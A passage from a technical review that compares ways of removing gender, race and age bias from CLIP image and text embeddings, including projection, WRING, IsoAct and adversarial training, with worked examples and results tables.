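The second term matters when the concepts overlap. Suppose the gender part of the query is closer to older people and contributes 0.06 of the 0.10 age bias. Removing it leaves an age bias of (0.10 − 0.06)/0.8, or 0.05, which is half the original. If the gender part is instead closer to younger people by the same amount, the age bias becomes (0.10 + 0.06)/0.8, or 0.20, which is double the original.

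The directions for two attributes can overlap substantially. Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models*, studied pictures of cars in which both the background and a nearby object are misleading cues to the type of car. CLIP's text directions for the two cues had a cosine similarity of 0.58, so removing one direction from the other would leave 81% of its length. A linear classifier trained on unedited embeddings had an accuracy of 38.7% on the worst-served group. After PRISM, a projection method, was applied with correct descriptions of both cues, accuracy on the worst-served group was only 17.7%. Mertia and colleagues suspect that the overlap caused the drop, though the projection may also have removed information about the cars.

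### What the factor changes in practice

The factor multiplies the query's scores for all images by the same number, so it cannot change the ranking of a search by itself. It matters when a program compares scores with a fixed threshold. For example, if a photo library tags every image that scores above 0.25, an image that scores 0.22 gets the tag when a factor of 1.25 raises its score to 0.275.

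Rescaling to unit length also matters in zero-shot classification, because each class's text embedding is rescaled by a different factor. Suppose projection removes a gender component of length 0.6 from the "nurse" embedding and one of length 0.28 from the "doctor" embedding, leaving lengths of 0.8 and 0.96. A photograph with no gender component scores 0.21 for "nurse" and 0.24 for "doctor" before projection. After projection and rescaling, it scores 0.26 and 0.25, so the label changes from doctor to nurse.

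Editing the image embeddings can change a search ranking for the same reason. Two photographs might both score 0.30 for a query with no gender component. If the edit removes a gender component of length 0.6 from one embedding and 0.2 from the other, rescaling to unit length raises their scores to 0.375 and 0.306, and the photograph with the stronger gender cues ranks higher.

Removing one attribute can also change a ranking because the remaining attributes then have more influence on the order. Suppose a query for "boss" adds 0.6 to the score of a man and subtracts 0.6 for a woman, and adds 0.3 for an older person and subtracts 0.3 for a younger one. In a collection with equal numbers of older men, younger men, older women and younger women, the top half of the results contains only men, half of them older. After gender is removed from the query, the order depends only on age, so the top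 half contains only older people, half of them women. A rotation that makes the query equally similar to men and women has the same effect, even if it leaves the query's similarity to older people unchanged.

Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, proves a related result for linear classifiers that learn to ignore some misleading cues but not others. Suppose that a classifier recognises nurses by adding up a score. The real evidence adds 1, being a woman adds 2 and being young adds 1.5, while being a man subtracts 2 and being older subtracts 1.5. An older female nurse scores 1 + 2 − 1.5 = 1.5, and the classifier recognises her because the total is positive. Once it ignores gender, her score falls to −0.5 and it misses her. The score of an older male nurse, the worst case, rises from −2.5 to −0.5. In this model, accuracy for the worst-served group never falls as the classifier ignores more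 cues, but accuracy for other groups can. Researchers call such losses the Whac-a-Mole effect. Methods other than projection can also have side effects of this kind. When Yasser and colleagues averaged attention heads, they reduced the gender bias for doctors but shifted it to nurses.

### Replacing what projection removes

WRING, the method that Gerych and colleagues propose, fills the gap that projection leaves. It represents each group by a vector, such as the average embedding of photographs of men or of women, and puts these vectors in the columns of a matrix $A$. The edited query is

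$$v'=v-Pv+\|Pv\|\,w,\qquad w=\frac{A(A^\top A)^{-1}\mathbf 1}{\|A(A^\top A)^{-1}\mathbf 1\|}$$

where $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones. The unit vector $w$ lies in the same subspace as the group vectors and has the same dot product with each of them. Because the new part is as long as the removed one, the query keeps its length, and its similarity to anything perpendicular to the subspace stays the same.

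Suppose the vectors for men and women are (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0.8, −0.6, 0). The first coordinate represents what they share, roughly "a person", and the second represents gender. The third contains everything else, including an age bias of 0.10. In this case $w$ is (1, 0, 0), and a query at (0.48, 0.36, 0.80) changes as follows:

| Edit, rescaled to length 1 | Query | Similarity to men | Similarity to women | Age bias |
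|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0.48, 0.36, 0.80) | 0.60 | 0.17 | 0.100 |
| Remove everything the group vectors span | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Remove only their difference | (0.51, 0, 0.86) | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.107 |
| WRING | (0.60, 0, 0.80) | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.100 |

The second row shows the projection that Gerych and colleagues compare with WRING, which removes the person along with the gender. The third row shows ordinary projection along the difference between the group averages, which keeps the person and comes close to WRING's result. For two groups, $w$ is always perpendicular to that difference, so the two edits can differ only in how much weight they give to the shared part.

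With WRING, the formula still has a term that can raise or lower the bias for concepts that overlap with the subspace. In simulations by Gerych and colleagues, the increases were smaller than with projection.

### Tests on FairFace and CelebA

Gerych and colleagues searched both datasets with words about appearance ("elegant"), behaviour ("bossy") and media portrayal ("exotic"). They removed either gender or race and measured both attributes afterwards. Their measure is the largest difference between a group's share of the top results and its share of the collection. The figures below, in percentage points, are averages over three CLIP models and the three lists of words, with group vectors estimated from images:

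| Dataset | Attribute removed | Its gap before | After projection | After SFID | After WRING |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace | Gender | 7.4 | 2.0 | 6.1 | 2.2 |
| FairFace | Race | 8.9 | 2.3 | 8.7 | 2.2 |
| CelebA | Gender | 20.7 | 7.5 | 18.8 | 7.5 |
| CelebA | Race | 7.1 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 3.8 |

Projection and WRING reduced the gap about equally, and SFID, which overwrites coordinates, did little. The methods differed more in how much they changed the gap for the other attribute, in either direction:

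| Dataset | Attribute removed | Other attribute | Projection | SFID | WRING |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace | Gender | Race | 1.7 | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| FairFace | Race | Gender | 2.1 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| CelebA | Gender | Race | 2.0 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| CelebA | Race | Gender | 12.9 | 2.8 | 0.9 |

The largest side effect came from removing race in CelebA. That dataset has no race labels, so Gerych and colleagues used CLIP to classify people as white or Black. Errors in those labels also affect the race vectors, so this result is less certain than those for FairFace.

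WRING clearly had smaller side effects than projection. The amplification factor cannot explain this, because scaling a query does not change which images rank highest, and the measure depends only on that ranking. Apart from their length, the queries edited by the two methods differ only by a multiple of $w$. The different side effects must therefore come from what $w$ contains, which is mostly the average face when the group vectors are averages of face photographs. A projection that removed only the difference between the groups would keep most of the average face, but Gerych and colleagues did not test one. Their results support keeping what the groups share, which may not require a rotation.

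The source of the group vectors mattered more than the choice between projection and rotation. Gerych and colleagues also estimated these vectors from text prompts. The next table averages the results over FairFace, CelebA and a set of dog pictures. Each cell gives the remaining gap, in points, for the attribute they removed, then the relative change in the gap for the other attribute.

| CLIP model | Unedited gap | Projection, text | Projection, images | WRING, text | WRING, images |
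|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 13.5 | 16.1 (−0.3%) | 4.7 (+20.8%) | 15.8 (+1.0%) | 4.5 (−1.5%) |
| ViT-L/14, OpenAI | 16.7 | 15.0 (−0.6%) | 4.8 (+26.7%) | 15.2 (−0.8%) | 4.8 (+0.4%) |
| ViT-L/14, LAION | 14.5 | 16.2 (+0.6%) | 4.0 (+5.3%) | 15.3 (+0.3%) | 4.4 (+1.6%) |

Text vectors had almost no side effects, but they failed to remove the bias and increased it in two of the three models. With image vectors, projection and WRING both removed about 70% of the bias. Projection's side effects varied widely, with standard deviations of 16 to 21 percentage points, so the 5.3% for the LAION model could be chance. The standard deviations for WRING with image vectors were 2 to 4 points.

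An earlier paper, *BendVLM* (Gerych, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), offers an explanation for the failure of text vectors. A query can be perpendicular to the difference between "male doctor" and "female doctor" and still be more similar to photographs of male doctors. In the paper's illustration, removing the text direction only halves the difference in average distance, from 0.10 to 0.05. *BendVLM* therefore adds a second step, which finds the labelled photographs closest to the query and adjusts the query to be equally similar to the men and the women among them. For two groups, the formula simplifies to projection along the difference between the two average photographs, followed by rescaling.

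Gerych and colleagues also had CLIP classify hair colour in CelebA after they removed gender. They compared the two methods with FairerCLIP, which requires training. The first figure in each cell is the accuracy for the worst-served group and the second is the accuracy gap, both in percent:

| Method | Gender | Age | Skin tone | Nose shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8 / 17.0 | 87.4 / 1.6 | 86.4 / 5.3 | 85.9 / 5.0 |
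| Projection | 78.9 / 11.9 | 85.1 / 5.1 | 85.3 / 6.4 | 84.6 / 7.3 |
| WRING | 80.6 / 9.2 | 85.6 / 4.1 | 85.0 / 8.9 | 85.2 / 5.2 |
| FairerCLIP | 84.8 / 11.7 | 82.7 / 13.5 | 83.3 / 12.8 | 84.2 / 13.5 |

FairerCLIP helped the worst-served gender group most, but it greatly widened the gaps for the other three attributes. WRING had the smallest gender gap and did slightly better than projection on age and nose shape, but its skin tone gap was 8.9 points, compared with 6.4 for projection and 5.3 for the unedited embeddings. If the gap is the difference in accuracy between the best- and worst-served groups, about 2.2 points of the increase over the unedited embeddings come from higher accuracy for the best-served group and 1.4 from lower accuracy for the worst-served group. The age gap also grew, from 1.6 to 4.1 points. WRING can therefore increase biases other than the one being removed, although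 the paper gives no error estimates for these figures and some of the differences may be noise.

The other test of usefulness used photographs of clothes. Gerych and colleagues conclude that WRING maintained accuracy, and most of the changes are within the noise. But for the LAION model, removing colour with image vectors lowered accuracy on tops from 0.81 to 0.63.

### Edits that stay on the sphere

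CLIP embeddings normally have length 1. Many search programs rely on this and rank images by dot product, which equals cosine similarity only at that length. Projection shortens the embeddings, so an image whose embedding falls to length 0.8 scores 20% lower than its cosine similarity. Dividing each embedding by its new length corrects the score but also amplifies other biases.

IsoAct, the method by Park and colleagues, moves each embedding along the sphere instead. It finds a direction $u$ with Fisher's discriminant, then chooses a neutral target $n$. To get the target, a classifier predicts the attribute for every training photograph. IsoAct averages the embeddings for which the most likely group has a probability below 0.7 and scales the result to length 1. For an embedding $x$, let $p=x\cdot u$ and $p_n=n\cdot u$. The edit is

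$$p^+=(1-\alpha)\,p+\alpha\,p_n,\qquad x^+=p^+u+\sqrt{1-(p^+)^2}\;\frac{x-pu}{\sqrt{1-p^2}}$$

The strength $\alpha$ sets how far the component along $u$ moves towards the target's, and the square roots keep the embedding's length at 1. IsoAct limits $p^+$ to the range from −1 to 1. When there are several directions, IsoAct repeats the edit for each in turn.

Keeping an embedding on the sphere does not prevent its other biases from growing. If $p$ is 0.6, $p_n$ is 0.1 and $\alpha$ is 1, the length of the part perpendicular to $u$ grows from 0.8 to 0.995. This raises an unrelated bias from 0.10 to 0.124, almost the same as after projection and rescaling. If $p_n$ is zero, IsoAct with $\alpha=1$ is exactly projection followed by rescaling. WRING avoids the increase because it keeps the removed length inside the attribute's subspace.

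*IndicFairFace* uses a different edit on the sphere to reduce differences between Indian states in searches such as "Indian person". It first removes directions by iterative nullspace projection, then moves each embedding only part of the way along the arc from its original position to the edited one. The paper reports that variation between states fell by about 37%, while retrieval accuracy fell by less than 1.5%. Its detailed results include reductions of more than 300% in a measure that cannot fall below zero, so the 37% figure needs checking.

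Park and colleagues compared IsoAct with SFID and with SPD, the subspace projection by Zhao and colleagues. They fitted each edit to 3,500 FairFace photographs, trained new linear probes on the edited embeddings, and tested them on 1,500 other photographs. They also applied the edits to 1,000 Flickr30K images and searched these with 5,000 captions. The results for CLIP ViT-B/32, in percent, were:

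| Attribute | Measure | Unedited | SFID | SPD | IsoAct | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Probe accuracy | 29.9 | 29.7 | 18.6 | 13.2 | 14.8 |
| Age | Recall@1 | 58.8 | 58.9 | 57.6 | 57.7 | – |
| Gender | Probe accuracy | 77.2 | 76.1 | 54.8 | 65.7 | 50.1 |
| Gender | Recall@1 | 58.8 | 57.1 | 58.1 | 58.7 | – |
| Race | Probe accuracy | 39.7 | 39.9 | 16.1 | 20.3 | 14.6 |
| Race | Recall@1 | 58.8 | 58.4 | 58.0 | 58.2 | – |

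IsoAct hid age better than SPD did, but SPD hid gender and race better. IsoAct's advantage in Recall@1 was at most 0.6 points, so keeping the embeddings on the sphere made little difference to this search. One reason is that SPD's embeddings were still close to the sphere, with an average error in length between 1% and 5%.

These probes were also weak. Zhao and colleagues predicted gender from the same encoder's embeddings with 94.7% accuracy, compared with 77.2% here. The small training set may explain part of the difference, and a stronger probe might recover more information from the edited embeddings.

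The benefit of a spherical edit was clearer in an artificial test with 400 points on a three-dimensional sphere. The two groups differed in longitude, and the edit was supposed to leave latitude unchanged. IsoAct kept every point within two degrees of its original latitude, while SPD kept 30.5% of points within that range.

Park and colleagues also adapted IsoAct to MERU, an image–text model whose embeddings lie on a curved surface called a hyperboloid. Probe accuracy for gender fell from 74.4% to 52.5% with IsoAct and to 60.0% with SPD. Recall@1 fell from 21.0% to 19.9% with IsoAct and to 20.5% with SPD. They found their clearest gains in a third kind of data, the positions of drug-like molecules in proteins, where an invalid edit can turn a rotation into something else. They did not compare IsoAct with WRING, or test whether removing one attribute from the face embeddings changed the bias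 for another.

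## Removing the attribute by training

Training can be more selective than projection, because a loss can reward an encoder for doing its task while penalising it for revealing gender. But training needs labelled photographs, computing time and a lot of tuning.

### An encoder against an adversary

Adversarial removal trains an encoder, whose output is the embedding $h$, together with two classifiers. The task classifier $p$ predicts a label $y$, such as an occupation, from $h$. The adversary $c$ predicts the protected attribute $g$ from the same $h$. Training alternates between two steps:

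1. Keep the encoder fixed and train the adversary to minimise $L(c(h),g)$.
2. Keep the adversary fixed and train the encoder and the task classifier to minimise

$$L(p(h),y)-\lambda\,L(c(h),g)$$

Here $L$ is the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that a classifier gives to the correct answer. The minus sign in the second step means that the encoder's objective improves when the adversary does worse. The adversary is then trained again, since the gender information may only have moved to a different part of the embedding.

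The weight $\lambda$ sets how much task performance the encoder gives up to hide gender. Suppose one version of the encoder has a task loss of 0.50 and an adversary loss of 0.10. A second version has a task loss of 0.60 and an adversary loss of 0.69, which is the loss of an adversary that always gives each gender a probability of 50%. With $\lambda=0.1$ the totals are 0.49 and 0.53, so minimizing the total selects the first version, which reveals gender. With $\lambda=1$ the totals are 0.40 and −0.09, so it selects the second. The switch happens at a $\lambda$ of about 0.17, but practitioners don't know this value in advance, so they try several.

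This loss has a flaw. If the adversary is 99% sure that a man is a woman, its loss is 4.6, so the encoder gains far more from a confidently wrong adversary than from an undecided one. Yet those embeddings still reveal gender to anyone who swaps the two answers. Alvi, Zisserman and Nellåker (2018), in *Turning a Blind Eye*, avoid this by replacing the second term with a confusion loss, which the encoder minimises:

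$$-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k$$

$K$ is the number of groups and $p_k$ is the adversary's probability for group $k$. For two groups, the confusion loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the adversary assigns each group a probability of 0.5. It is 2.3 when the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01, regardless of which group the person belongs to.

### The cost in early experiments

Alvi and colleagues trained an age classifier on photographs of film actors from IMDB-WIKI, in which the women tend to be younger than the men. They first discarded 90,000 of 150,000 images because a commercial face service disagreed with the age or gender label. The ordinary classifier underestimated women's ages and overestimated men's. Training the classifier to remove gender information reduced the KL divergence between the predicted age distributions for women and men from 0.049 to 0.027. Accuracy to within one age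 bin fell from 78.9% to 78.1% on a gender-balanced test set.

Removing an attribute can even raise accuracy if the training data are skewed in a way that the test data are not. Alvi and colleagues trained a gender classifier only on women up to 30 and men over 40. It classified 70% of a balanced test set correctly, and 86% when they also removed age. When they trained on old women and young men instead, removing age raised accuracy from 62% to 82%.

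Wang, Zhao and colleagues applied an adversary to the object and activity classifiers whose leakage they had measured. They trained the task classifier first, then the adversary, and only then set the two against each other. For comparison, the table includes their test with the people blacked out. All figures are percentages or percentage points:

| Images | Method | Model leakage | Amplification | F1 |
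|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | None | 70.46 | 9.93 | 53.75 |
| COCO | People blacked out | 64.00 | 5.29 | 41.81 |
| COCO | Adversary | 64.92 | 4.57 | 52.54 |
| imSitu | None | 76.93 | 20.47 | 40.11 |
| imSitu | People blacked out | 63.14 | 10.08 | 22.75 |
| imSitu | Adversary | 62.65 | 6.63 | 37.85 |

The adversary cut amplification by 54% on COCO and 68% on imSitu, while F1 fell by 1.2 and 2.3 points. This is a much smaller loss than from hiding the people, which also hides what they are holding. The test trained new attackers on the debiased models' outputs, which is fairer than checking whether the original adversary had failed. On the balanced training sets, the adversary cut amplification to 2.51 and 4.64, but F1 fell by a further 3.9 and 3.6 points.

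The adversary worked best on the last convolutional layer. On COCO, amplification was 6.54 with an adversary one block earlier and 8.02 when the network had to mask pixels of the photograph. However, the masked photographs show what the network uses as a gender cue, which is sometimes the face, sometimes clothing, and sometimes the whole person.

### Small trained additions to CLIP

Fine-tuning CLIP's own weights against an adversary can increase gender bias and damage retrieval. When Berg and colleagues did this on FairFace, gender MaxSkew rose from 0.233 to 0.688, almost the maximum, so nearly all of the top 1,000 results showed one gender. Recall@5 on Flickr30K fell from 86.1% to 18.6%. This could happen because training rewards the encoder when the adversary is wrong, and separating men and women in the embeddings can make the adversary confidently predict the wrong gender.

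The method leaves both encoders frozen and trains only two prompt tokens, which are vectors inserted before the words of a query. The adversary predicts the gender of each face from its similarity scores with ten sentences, such as "A photo of a smart person". Training needs gender labels for the faces. It also applies CLIP's usual matching loss to captioned photographs from Flickr30K, so that the tokens don't ruin the query.

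With both losses, MaxSkew fell from 0.233 to 0.113, ImageNet accuracy fell by about 1%, and recall@5 on Flickr30K rose from 85.9% to 88.5%. Tokens trained only to match Flickr30K captions reached 90.6%, so adding the adversary lowered recall by about two points. Without the matching loss, MaxSkew fell further, to 0.073, but recall dropped to 64.2%. Much of that drop probably comes from the tokens themselves, since inserting two untrained ones had already lowered recall to 70.1%.

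Seth, Hemani and Agarwal (2023), in *DeAR*, change the image embedding instead. They first train a classifier for gender, race and age on FairFace and then freeze it. Next they train a matrix $R$ that adds a correction to each embedding, $v'=v+Rv$, by minimising

$$w_1\|v'-v\|+w_2\,m(v')-w_3\,L(c(v'),g)$$

The first term keeps the embedding close to the original. In the second, $m(v')$ is the highest probability that the classifier gives to any group, so minimising it makes the classifier unsure. Seth and colleagues added this term because the third on its own only made the classifier swap one label for another. (The full loss adds up the last two terms for all three attributes.)

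For CLIP ViT-B/32 and flattering captions, gender MaxSkew in the top 1,000 FairFace results fell from 0.29 to 0.17. ImageNet accuracy fell from 58.1% to 55.8%, and accuracy at recognizing facial emotions fell from 43.8% to 39.6%. The larger drop in emotion accuracy fits the earlier suspicion that gender and expression share features. Training a separate correction for each attribute and applying them in turn was far worse, with an ImageNet accuracy of 44.4%.

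Dehdashtian, Wang and Boddeti (2024), in *FairerCLIP*, do without an adversary. They learn one map for image embeddings and one for text embeddings, and each output of a map is a weighted sum of similarities to the $n$ training examples:

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\theta_i\,k(x_i,x)$$

The kernel $k$ is 1 for identical embeddings and falls towards 0 as they move apart, so $f$ can follow curved patterns. If $Z_I$ and $Z_T$ are the mapped images and texts, $Y$ the task label and $S$ the protected attribute, training maximises

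$$D(Z_I,Y)-\tau_I D(Z_I,S)+D(Z_T,Y)-\tau_T D(Z_T,S)+\tau_z D(Z_I,Z_T)$$

$D$ measures dependence by summing squared covariances, and the last term keeps images and texts matched. When one map is fixed, the best version of the other solves an eigenvalue problem, so the method alternates between updating the two maps. Dehdashtian and colleagues report that the method is 4 to 10 times faster than earlier training methods.

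For two groups, $D(Z,S)$ is zero whenever the average outputs are equal, so a nonlinear probe might still detect gender, as with LEACE.

FairerCLIP can use real labels or CLIP's zero-shot guesses. It updates the task-label guesses after each round but keeps the attribute guesses fixed, because the embeddings reveal less about the attribute as training proceeds. *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees Across Modalities* (Lian, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested it on hair colour in CelebA. The recall gap between groups defined by gender and age, measured for the hair colour where it was larger, fell from 45.0 to 41.4 points, and F1 fell from 54.0 to 53.1. In the comparison with rotation, FairerCLIP widened the gaps for attributes it was not meant to change.

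### Why one side is not enough

CLIP compares images with texts, so an edit to one of them can spoil the comparison. In this invented example, the coordinates stand for cooking, gender and washing up. A photograph of a woman cooking and its caption, "a woman cooking", are both at (0.8, −0.6, 0). Another caption, "a person cooking and washing up", is at (0.9, 0, 0.44). Removing gender and rescaling to length 1 gives these similarities to the photograph:

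| What the edit changes | Its own caption | The other caption |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| The photograph | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| The photograph and the captions | 1.00 | 0.90 |

If gender is removed only from the photograph's embedding, the wrong caption scores higher than the right one, because the right caption's embedding still has a gender component that nothing in the photograph's embedding matches. Removing gender from both embeddings restores the match. But "a man cooking" would then have the same embedding as "a woman cooking", so a search that names a gender would no longer work.

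Zhang, Guo and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Joint Vision-Language Social Bias Removal for CLIP*, argue that applying the same edit to image and text embeddings is not enough either, because the two can have different biases. In their association tests, CLIP's image embeddings linked men with careers, while its text embeddings had significant effects for science and race. CLIP-clip, which deletes the same coordinates from both, would miss such differences. Zhang et al. ran 12 tests and counted $p$ below 0.1 as significant, so about one result could be due to chance.

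A method published at CVPR 2025 keeps CLIP frozen and trains a small module $B$ to estimate the biased part of an embedding. The edited image and text embeddings are $v-B(v)$ and $t-B(t)$. Training uses photographs of faces labelled with age, race and gender. A program turns the labels into captions such as "This is a photo of a middle-aged white male." and makes a second version of each caption with the gender swapped. One loss trains both captions, after editing, to be as similar to a large set of photographs as the original caption was before editing. The other loss makes the biased parts of a matching image and text alike by comparing how each relates to other images or texts.

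The results below are for gender in CLIP ViT-B/16, after training on FairFace. The text-only edit is the calibrated projection from *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts*. Recall is for searches with a text query.

| Method | MaxSkew, FairFace | MaxSkew, FACET | ImageNet accuracy | Recall@5, Flickr30K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.218 | 0.478 | 68.3% | 85.5% |
| CLIP-clip | 0.103 | 0.478 | 68.0% | 83.0% |
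| Text-only edit | 0.161 | 0.460 | 65.1% | 86.1% |
| Joint training | 0.080 | 0.446 | 68.1% | 84.3% |
| Joint training without the alignment loss | 0.095 | 0.436 | 67.8% | 83.4% |

Joint training removed most of the skew on FairFace but lost 0.3 points on ImageNet and 1.2 points of recall. The text-only edit lost 3.2 points on ImageNet but slightly improved recall, so editing only one side does not always worsen image-text matching. Aligning the two biases helped only modestly with gender but more with race, where FairFace skew was 0.353 with the alignment loss and 0.492 without it.

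Lian and colleagues tested one-sided editing more directly, using their own training-free method. Skew on Flickr30K (multiplied by 100) fell from 20.3 to 13.4 when they edited only images, to 13.3 when they edited only texts, and to 11.8 when they edited both. Editing either one alone achieved most of the reduction that editing both did.

### Causal adjustment with a trained mapper

*CABIN* (Pang, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) trains on general captioned photographs instead of labelled faces. It uses 10 million image-caption pairs from the web to train a mapper, a small network that turns a text embedding into the matching image embedding. It then maps "a photo of male nurse" and "a photo of female nurse" into image space and projects the difference between them out of every image embedding.

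They then apply backdoor adjustment, a formula from causal inference for cases where a third factor affects both the input and the prediction:

$$P(Y\mid \text{set}(X))=\sum_a P(Y\mid X,a)\,P(a)$$

Suppose a model gives someone in a white coat a 0.9 probability of being a nurse if the person is labeled a woman and 0.3 if labeled a man. With equal numbers of women and men, the adjusted probability is 0.6 for everyone. To get $P(a)$, the method needs each group's share of the test collection.

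However, the formula that Pang and colleagues print for $P(Y\mid X,a)$ gives the same value for every $a$. Averaging these values changes nothing, so the method's effect seems to come entirely from the projection.

On FACET, with CLIP ResNet-50, gender MaxSkew fell from 0.36 to 0.15, compared with 0.19 for DeAR, and accuracy fell from 51.9% to 51.7%. These skew figures need checking, because four pairs of values for unedited CLIP are the same to two decimals as pairs that Seth and colleagues reported for FairFace under other conditions. One of those FairFace pairs was for a different model.

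### How trained removal fails

An adversary can fail to predict an attribute because it is too weak, even when the attribute is still easy to recover. Alvi and colleagues reduced the accuracy of gender prediction from 99% to 56% when they removed gender, ancestry and pose from an age classifier. Their adversaries appear to be single layers, which cannot detect nonlinear patterns. Prompt tokens do not change the image embeddings, so a gender probe trained on those embeddings would be exactly as accurate as before.

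DeAR has a similar weakness. It multiplies each embedding by the matrix $I+R$, and unless that matrix maps some direction to zero, a new linear probe can undo the correction. The frozen classifier is not retrained on the corrected embeddings. Lowering its accuracy can still improve a search, because the query is not adjusted to the correction either.

Results also depend on tuning. Jung and colleagues, who propose a rival method, point out that DeAR's adversarial training is sensitive to its learning rate, weight decay and three loss weights. Seth and colleagues saw the skew for race in another model, FLAVA, rise from 0.31 to 0.37 because training overshot and changed which group was favoured. Zhang and colleagues chose among five loss weights and three layer sizes (*Supplementary Materials for Joint Vision-Language Social Bias Removal for CLIP*). A team with few labelled photographs would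 struggle to make such choices reliably.

A method trained on one set of faces may not work on another. Training against Berg and colleagues' adversary on UTKFace lowered gender skew by 35% on UTKFace but only 8% on FairFace. When Zhang and colleagues used UTKFace to remove race from CLIP ViT-H/14, skew fell from 0.548 to 0.415 on UTKFace but rose from 0.538 to 0.761 on FairFace.

Bias is even harder to remove from images of whole scenes. Seth and colleagues collected 4,934 photographs of people in 24 kinds of scene, and on these DeAR lowered gender skew for flattering captions only from 0.13 to 0.10. The joint method also reduced skew only slightly on FACET, but its skew formula exaggerates the bias. The formula compares the results with equal shares of men and women, whatever the collection contains. If three quarters of the images showed men, a random ranking would already score about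 0.41, so the joint method's 0.446 would be close to the best that a fair ranking could do.

### When training is worth its cost

Computing time is seldom the obstacle, as Berg and colleagues needed about three hours on one graphics processor. Labels and tuning cost more, and for image search they seem to buy little. Lian and colleagues compared trained and untrained methods on Flickr30K with CLIP ViT-L/14:

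| Method | Trains a new component? | Recall@5 | MaxSkew × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 91.0% | 20.3 |
| Prompt tokens | Yes | 87.2% | 12.9 |
| FairerCLIP | Yes | 87.9% | 12.2 |
| CLIP-clip | No | 87.7% | 11.7 |
| Lian and colleagues | No | 90.4% | 11.8 |

The paper's own method takes gender directions from text and removes only part of each embedding's gender component. A formula sets how much stays. For example, it reduces a component of length 0.6 to 0.24.

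They conclude that neither training nor attribute labels give a systematic advantage in fairness. They were testing their own method against rivals, and they blame the rivals' results partly on training with faces. The prompt tokens did better in Berg and colleagues' own tests, where the matching loss used Flickr30K photographs. The study that reached this conclusion also compared trained and untrained versions of PRISM, which is a cleaner comparison. On FACET, the average gender gap was 8.1 points with training and 8.6 without, a small advantage at best.

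For a search engine built on CLIP, it therefore makes sense to start by editing the finished embeddings. Training becomes worthwhile if tests on the engine's own photographs show that editing leaves too much bias or removes too much content, and if enough of those photographs are labeled for training.

Training is easier to justify when a team is already building a classifier, because it has the task labels and a training run. Adding an adversary then requires only attribute labels and one more weight to tune. Alvi and colleagues took the attribute labels from separate datasets, so the same photographs don't need both task and attribute labels. The adversary is likely to help most when the attribute and the task are linked far more strongly in the training photographs than in the photographs the classifier will be used on, as when the women in the training set are young and the men are older.

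## Keeping the content that a task needs

A team has to decide which information counts as gender, whether it edits finished embeddings or trains an adversary. A skateboard in a COCO photograph makes it more likely that the person is a man, so an edit that removes everything predictive of gender would also remove information about the skateboard, which a search for "skateboarder" needs.

### How much of a photograph predicts gender

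Meister, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*, measured how well separate parts of a photograph predict gender in COCO and in OpenImages, another large collection of everyday scenes. They hid or distorted part of every image, trained a ResNet-50 to classify gender from what remained, and tested it on images altered in the same way. For the simplest inputs, such as average colour, they trained smaller classifiers. Their score, the AUC, is the chance of ranking a random man and a random woman correctly, so guessing scores 50%. These are the results for COCO:

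| What the classifier receives | AUC |
|---|---|
| The whole image | 93.4% |
| The person on a black background | 92.7% |
| The background, with the person's exact outline filled in | 79.6% |
| A list of which of COCO's 80 objects are present | 75.4% |
| The person's silhouette | 74.8% |
| The background, with a rectangle over the person | 70.8% |
| The positions of 17 points on the body | 64.8% |
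| The same points, centred and scaled to one size | 58.0% |
| A white rectangle showing the person's size and place | 58.0% |
| The image's average red, green and blue | 58.0% |
| The centre of that rectangle only | 51.5% |

To isolate colour, Meister and colleagues shrank the images until the shapes disappeared. At 28 by 28 pixels, the classifier scored 61.9% on colour images and 51.9% on grey ones, so nearly all of the remaining signal came from colour. They suggest this is because many photographs of men show grassy sports fields, while many photographs of women are close-ups of lighter-skinned people. The size and pose of the people are consistent with this. Women fill 18% of the image on average and men 13%, and the poses that the classifier rates as most male are those of small, active figures, such as people jumping.

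Skateboards, ties and snowboards are the objects most strongly associated with men, and hair driers, handbags and teddy bears with women. But the signal does not depend on a few stereotyped objects, since a classifier given only 30 randomly chosen objects scored 66.8%, and one given 10 scored 58.0%. The signal also extends beyond COCO. When rectangles covered the people, a classifier trained on COCO scored 60.7% on OpenImages.

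Meister and colleagues also repeated an experiment by Wang, Zhao and colleagues, in which an adversary is used to train a network to mask the pixels that reveal gender. They found 76.8% of the masked pixels in the background and conclude that such methods remove more of the scene than of the person. That is true by area, but the background fills most of a typical photograph. If people take up about 15% of the image, a mask placed at random would put 85% of its pixels in the background. The masks covered 20.4% of the background on average, which by the same rough calculation means about 35% of the person. The network therefore masked a larger share of the person than of the background, but it still hid a fifth of the background, where many of the objects are.

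They conclude that nobody can remove gender from a collection of images without removing information that object recognition needs. They recommend accepting that the groups' photographs differ, reporting results for each group, and using methods that take gender into account, such as a separate classifier for each group.

The experiments by Meister and colleagues show that cues to gender are everywhere. They are weaker evidence of how much removing those cues would harm object recognition, because Meister and colleagues did not measure this. Some of the cues are also faint, and they stress that a cue can exist without harming anyone. Unlike an edit to pixels, an edit to an embedding can remove a gender direction and keep the information that a skateboard is present. That information will still help a probe guess gender, however, so hiding gender from every possible probe would mean removing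 it too.

### Irrelevant, requested or informative

How much gender or age information to remove depends on its relevance to the task. In a search for "a photo of a doctor", gender is irrelevant, and removing it completely takes away one group's direct advantage, as the search engine's operator wants. The edit removes little else if the bias direction is accurate, but if that direction partly encodes occupation, the edit also removes some of the information that identifies doctors.

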